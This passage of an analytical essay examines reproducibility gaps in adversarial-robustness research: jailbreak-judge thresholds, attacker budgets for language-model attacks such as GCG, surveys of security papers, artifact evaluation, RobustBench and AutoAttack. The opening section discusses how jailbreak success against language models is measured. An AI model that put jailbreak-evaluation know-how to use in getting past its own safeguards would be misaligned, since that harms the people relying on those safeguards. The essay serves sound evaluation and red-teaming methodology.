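The judge that scores the replies also has a threshold. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5,269,564 replies from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT gives a score, and they counted anything above 0.5 as a jailbreak. The HarmBench judge answers yes or no, and they counted a reply as a jailbreak if "yes" was the most likely answer. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for individual attacks and up to 24 for individual models, and the difference varied enough to change rankings. They had no human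 labels for these replies, so they could not tell which judge was more accurate.

Human labels changed the conclusion in a smaller case. On 313 harmful prompts, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 as safe on 87.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78.9%, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated them as safe on 92% and 90%, and that difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.38).

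A judge's mistakes also add up when an attack tries many prompts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe replies as jailbreaks, an attack that makes 250 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

### No agreed budget and no fixed model

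Image papers can state a perturbation budget such as 8/255 and compare defences at the same value. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed equivalent for language models. Jain and colleagues explain that invisible changes help an attacker little when no person checks the prompt, and they propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. They set their limit at 513,000 model evaluations, while Robey and colleagues count about 256,000 for each GCG string. The n-gram proposal combines a computing budget with a limit on how improbable the text may be. Under that rule, a perplexity threshold is both part of the attacker's budget and a setting of the defence, so omitting it leaves both undefined.

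Publishing the settings is not enough to reproduce a test on a hosted model, because the provider can change the model without notice and a later team may be unable to run the version that the paper tested. *You've Changed* (2025) presents a statistical method for detecting such changes from a model's output. The average perplexity of text from two of OpenAI's hosted models, measured with GPT-2, was about 24 for one and 5.8 for the other. A perplexity threshold set on one model's replies would therefore probably reject a very different share of the other's. When a hosted model judges whether an attack succeeded, as GPT-4 did in some of the SmoothLLM tests, an update to the judge can also change the measured success rate while the defence stays the same. Authors can reduce these problems by stating the exact model version and test dates and releasing the replies, so that others can at least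 score the same text again.

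## How common are the gaps, and have reporting standards reduced them?

### How often security papers describe their settings

The large surveys of machine-learning papers count how often papers describe hyperparameters in general, release code or give results that others can repeat. None of them counts missing quantisation or rejection thresholds, so they give only indirect evidence of how common those gaps are.

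Olszewski and colleagues carried out the largest such survey in computer security. They collected 744 papers that trained a machine-learning model and were published between 2013 and 2022 at four leading conferences (CCS, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS). Two people read each paper and rated its description of hyperparameters as complete, partial or absent. They rated the description complete in 312 papers (42%), partial in 165 (22%) and absent in 267 (36%). The share with a complete description ranged from 38% at USENIX Security to 47% at CCS.

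A defence paper could describe its network fully, omit its rejection threshold and still score 2, because the survey's examples of hyperparameters are the number of nodes, the activation functions and the loss function. The sample also covers every use of machine learning in security, including password guessing and malware detection, and the survey does not report defences against adversarial examples separately.

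Code can supply values that a paper omits, but about 60% of the papers had no code. The team tried to run the code from the other 298, allowing an hour to fix problems and ten hours for training. They could not run the code from 56% of these papers. Only 20% had code that ran and came within 5% of the published result, or about 8% of all 744 papers. Some of the code that failed might have worked with more time. People can also read a threshold in code that does not run, so the 56% overstates how often released code fails to fill this gap.

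The survey's figures on trained models and data splits matter more for thresholds. Only 17% of the released artifacts (code, data and other files behind a paper) included a trained model. For the rest, other teams have to train a new model and recalculate the threshold. Only 22% had a fixed split of the data into training, validation and test sets. Without one, other teams can't be sure which clean images were used to set the original threshold.

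A much smaller review, by Arp and colleagues, deals more directly with how authors choose their settings. The reviewers checked 30 security papers from 2011 to 2021 for ten common mistakes, including biased parameter selection, which means letting the test data influence the choice of settings. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that they marked most of the papers "unclear from text" on this point, meaning they could not tell whether the mistake had been made. The sample is small, and most of the papers were not about adversarial examples.

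### Surveys of defences

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, examined 35 published defences while building a system for combining them. They found public code for 24, left out four that work on tabular data instead of images, and tried the other 20. Fourteen gave consistent results, some after small repairs, and six had bugs that the team could not fix.

Only six of the 35 defences concern adversarial examples. The others deal with problems such as privacy, fairness and stolen models. Four of the six had public code, and all four worked. That is a better record than the whole sample's, but it covers very few defences. Only one of the six, MagNet, rejects inputs, and none quantises them.

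The Landseer paper also omits the rejection threshold for MagNet, listing only the noise level and a penalty on large weights in its table of settings. MagNet can pass a reconstructed image to the classifier without rejecting anything, so readers cannot tell from the table whether its detector was switched on.

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews security defences that use generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce artificial data and another to tell it from real data. The revised review covers publications up to June 2026. Of the 231 with original experiments, 192 (83%) reported hyperparameters and 17 (7%) came with public code, data or models from their authors.

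The 83% is about twice the share of papers that Olszewski and colleagues scored as complete. The GAN review counted an item as present if readers could identify it, without judging whether the description was adequate. This looser test probably explains much of the difference.

The review lists thresholds among the details needed to rebuild a defence, but it does not count how many studies state them. It does count how many report false positive rates, and only 64 of the 231 studies did. Even if all 64 were among the 161 studies about detection, at least 60% of the detection studies gave no false positive rate.

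Readers can sometimes calculate a rate that a paper omits. Suppose a paper reports that its detector catches 90% of attacks and that 90% of the inputs it flags are attacks. If the test set held 100 attacks and 1,000 clean inputs, the detector caught 90 attacks and wrongly flagged 10 clean inputs, a false positive rate of 1%. If the test set held 1,000 of each, the detector wrongly flagged 100 clean inputs, a rate of 10%. To calculate the false positive rate, readers therefore need to know the make-up of the test set, which 67 of the 231 studies did not report.

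Only 16 studies reported repeated runs. This matters for thresholds because they can vary greatly between runs, as Shire and Kim found.

The review is weak evidence about adversarial examples, because only 21 of its 289 publications are mainly about making models robust to manipulated inputs. Most of the others are about detecting threats such as network intrusions. The team also could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports it wanted to read in full.

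### Audits by AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have used AI agents to check far more papers than people could check by hand. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference with their code. They found code for 87. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Most were missing code or code that differed from the paper's description. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

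Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong and about 8% to be right but trivial. The agent therefore raised few false alarms, but this check did not measure how many problems it missed. A threshold whose value differs between the paper and the code would be a typical mismatch, but an unexplained threshold with the same value in both would not count.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited volunteers to pick papers from another large machine-learning conference and have coding agents test the papers' claims. It ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, and an automated judge checked the published logbooks. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. The judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them (12%). In 23%, at least one claim was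 contradicted or disputed.

These percentages are hard to interpret as error rates. Participants chose their own papers, and some tested the claims only on a small scale, so a claim they did not confirm may still be true. The first 750 people to apply received $20 each in computing credit, which would pay for little adversarial training of a large model.

The 242 papers on which independent teams reached conflicting results could be more useful for finding missing settings, because two teams that fill the same gap with different values may get different results. The logbooks are supposed to record each team's simplifications, so someone could check how many of the conflicts arose this way.

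### What the standards ask for

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) includes a checklist for such defences. The items include stating what the attacker knows and may change, releasing the code and trained models, and listing all the hyperparameters of the attacks used. For a defence that rejects inputs, they also include reporting a ROC curve.

The curve does not show which threshold the authors would use in practice or how they would choose it. The checklist explicitly calls for the attack's hyperparameters but relies mainly on the released code for the defence's.

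NeurIPS introduced a general reproducibility checklist in 2019. In the first version, it asked authors for the range of hyperparameter values they considered, how they chose among them, and the final values. In a later version, it asks whether the paper gives the necessary training and test details, including hyperparameters and "how they were chosen". Both versions cover thresholds and cut points if authors consider them hyperparameters. Authors fill in the checklist themselves and may answer "no" if they give a reason.

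Artifact evaluation relies on other people to check the work. After a conference accepts a paper, its authors can submit their code and data to a committee of volunteers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines three badges, which Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, describe as follows:

- "Artifacts Available" means that the files are online.
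- "Artifacts Functional" means that the code runs with little or no modification.
- "Results Reproduced" means that an independent team obtained the paper's results.

None of the badges requires authors to justify their settings. A program that produces the published detection rate can earn all three, even if the authors tuned its threshold on the test images.

### Applying the standards to thermometer encoding and AmI

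Thermometer encoding and AmI both date from 2018, before the guide and the NeurIPS checklist existed. The table shows which problems in the two papers each standard would probably have exposed if the authors had followed it.

| Problem | Guide by Carlini and colleagues | NeurIPS checklist | "Results Reproduced" badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: no reason for using 16 levels | no | yes | no |
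| Thermometer encoding: wrong index in the printed formula | only through the code | no | no |
| Thermometer encoding: white-box attack weaker than black-box attack | yes | no | no |
| AmI: β never defined | only through the code | probably not | no |
| AmI: no criterion or range for choosing β | no | yes, in the 2019 version | no |
| AmI: no perturbation budget | yes | possibly | no |
| AmI: detection rates that a later team could not repeat | no | no | possibly |

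The guide's most important check for thermometer encoding is whether the authors' adaptive attack does more damage than every other attack. The published figures for 16 levels fail this check. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the original result before they broke the defence, so an evaluator could have awarded the badge even though the defence did not work.

The guide also clearly covers AmI's missing budget, since a description of the attacker has to include it. The choice of β is a harder case because Tao and colleagues wrote that they chose it using 100 unaltered images, so they could honestly have answered "yes" if asked whether they had explained their choice. The 2019 wording is stricter because it calls for the range of values considered, which the AmI paper does not give.

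None of the three standards explicitly asks authors to define every symbol in their formulas. The AmI paper gives β the value 60, so authors and reviewers checking only for missing values would have found nothing wrong. A rule requiring authors to define every symbol would add very little work.

The last row is uncertain because the later team's set-up may have caused the rerun to fail. An evaluator with access to the original computers might have reproduced the published rates. If not, they could have asked the designers which part of the code was behaving differently, and the question would have come up in 2018 instead of 2023.

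### Which defences a public benchmark accepts

A benchmark can avoid many reporting problems by requiring researchers to submit a working model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks, with a fixed limit on the perturbation, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Researchers can download many of the ranked models with their trained weights, so they don't have to guess the settings.

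The 2020 rules admit only classifiers that generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the input, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

The first rule excludes most input quantisers because their gradients are zero almost everywhere, and the *RobustBench* paper gives quantisation as an example. Thermometer encoding and Xu and colleagues' bit-depth squeezer are therefore excluded from the benchmark. Khalid and colleagues' smooth quantiser could qualify or not, depending on one hyperparameter, its steepness (z). At a distance of 0.5 from the cut, its slope is about 0.35 with the steepness used for learned cuts (z = 5), but less than a billionth with the one used for fixed cuts (z = 50).

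The second rule excludes defences that add random noise or apply random transformations, such as Barrage of Random Transforms. The ranking also cannot fairly score defences that reject inputs, because it measures how often a classifier gives the right label and has no column for false positives.

These limits are technically justified, because attacking a quantiser properly usually takes a method adapted to it, such as BPDA, which a benchmark cannot easily automate. But they also exclude most of the defences whose results depend on a cut point or rejection threshold, and those defences would benefit most from a complete public copy.

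### Testing the attack is a separate matter

AutoAttack, one of several tools for checking whether researchers attacked a defence hard enough, combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. *RobustBench* uses it. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. Teams that run the standard version use the same settings, so AutoAttack addresses unspecified hyperparameters on the attacker's side.

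*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) looks for signs that an attack failed for technical reasons, such as zero gradients. Zero gradients would have raised doubts about a standard gradient attack on thermometer encoding.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. The test modifies the defended classifier so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, then runs the original attack on it. If the attack fails to find these examples, it is too weak to show that the real defence is robust. The original attack failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences.

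A paper can pass all these tests without stating its threshold. Thermometer encoding, whose paper states every setting, probably would have failed them. The tests also require the complete defended model, so an outside team that has to guess the rejection threshold can only test its own version of the defence.

### Has artifact evaluation made a difference?

USENIX Security began evaluating artifacts in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the share of papers with code between the years before 2020 and the period from 2020 to 2022 (p = 0.068).

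This is weak evidence that evaluation had no effect. The comparison covers all four conferences, but only USENIX Security had a committee during those years. The test also had little chance of finding a significant change. It seems to have shuffled ten yearly figures between a group of seven and a group of three, which allows only 120 groupings. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/120, or about 0.008, which is above the team's significance threshold of 0.005.

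They also noticed that code submitted to the USENIX committee ran more often than other code from the same conference, but they call this anecdotal because the numbers were too small to test. Submission is voluntary, and authors with well-organised code are probably more likely to submit, so the difference may have existed before anyone evaluated the code.

Olszewski and colleagues' 2025 follow-up has a better design because it includes conferences without artifact evaluation committees. It covers 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four other security conferences, two of which, ACSAC and WiSec, began evaluating artifacts in 2017. The last column of the table compares evaluated and unevaluated code from the same conference. It gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share that ran.

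| Conference | Evaluation committee | Code that ran | Advantage of evaluated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSAC | since 2017 | 40% | 7 to 54 percentage points |
| WiSec | since 2017 | 20% | −18 to 27 percentage points |
| EuroS&P | none | 36% | – |
| AsiaCCS | none | 29% | – |

Evaluated code clearly ran more often than unevaluated code at ACSAC, but not at WiSec. Self-selection could again explain part of the difference at ACSAC. Code from ACSAC ran only slightly more often than code from EuroS&P, which had no evaluation committee. Across the four conferences, the share of papers with code rose from about 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023. Evaluation is unlikely to be the only cause, because two of the four had no committee.

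ACSAC's evaluators and authors exchanged messages for about a month, and the authors could fix problems as they came up. WiSec's committee tried to reproduce the results and then told the authors how it went. Olszewski and colleagues think ACSAC's exchange probably helped, although the conferences also differ in size and staffing. Evaluators could also use such an exchange to ask why a program contains a particular threshold.

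Code that earned a badge may not work years later. In the follow-up, 24% of the artifacts with a "Results Reproduced" badge did not run, and another 10% needed special hardware or software. One paper had all three badges, but its online files produced only supplementary figures. Some of these badges may have been correct when the committee awarded them, since files disappear and software changes.

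Machine-learning conferences have seen a larger change in code availability. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. NeurIPS introduced both its checklist and a policy encouraging code submission that year, so the rise cannot be credited to the checklist alone. The 87% that Iversen and colleagues found for 2025 suggests the rise has continued.

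More papers now come with code, which makes it easier to look up a missing threshold. It is unknown whether more papers state or explain their thresholds, because none of these comparisons measured this.

### Cost, box-ticking and unexplained code

Checking other people's code takes a lot of work. The 2023 survey took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing time, and evaluation committees depend on volunteers. Heye and colleagues propose using language models for part of this work. Their toolkit rates how reproducible a paper seems, tries to set up and run its code, and looks for common methodological mistakes.

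The results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, the toolkit correctly judged whether code would run for 72% of papers. But 74% of the papers in that test had code that did not run without extra work, so a program that always answered "does not run" would have scored slightly higher. The first stage, meant to save time by discarding papers whose code has no chance of running, discarded six of 130 papers, and three of those had working code.

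Heye and colleagues used small models that were already old in 2026, and better ones would probably run more of the code. They may not help as much with thresholds, because neither a person nor a model can find an explanation that a paper leaves out. The toolkit did little better than chance at detecting biased parameter selection, the category in which Arp and colleagues could not judge most papers.

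Another objection is that authors tick boxes without doing what the boxes require. Iversen and colleagues observe that hardly anyone checks the answers to reproducibility checklists against the code. They suggest that authors run an automated audit before submission and that reviewers run one afterwards. About half of their auditing agent's findings come with a small program that demonstrates the problem, so a person can confirm them quickly. Such an audit should work well for checking, for example, whether the code uses the threshold stated in the paper.

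Released code can also make an unexplained choice look settled, because the final program rarely shows which other values the researchers tried. *Landseer* proposes a standard record for each defence that lists its parameters, expected inputs and target results. The record would include the threshold but has no entry for how the designers chose it.

Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues recommend releasing more material for each result, including trained models, evaluation scripts and lists of the data in each split. This would particularly help with thresholds, because another team could use the trained model and the list of clean calibration images to recalculate the threshold and check that none of those images were also in the test set.

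For a defence that rejects inputs, authors could also easily publish the score of every test image, since a test with 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial images produces only 20,000 numbers. Readers could then calculate both error rates at any threshold without running the model, although they would still need a new attack if the original one had been designed for a particular threshold.

Authors should print the threshold in the paper even if they release everything else, because a printed number does not depend on any software. The 2025 follow-up found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. Sharma and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published results of one well-known form of adversarial training because its code depended on an outdated version of Nvidia's software. Packaging code with the software it needs delays this problem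 but does not remove it.
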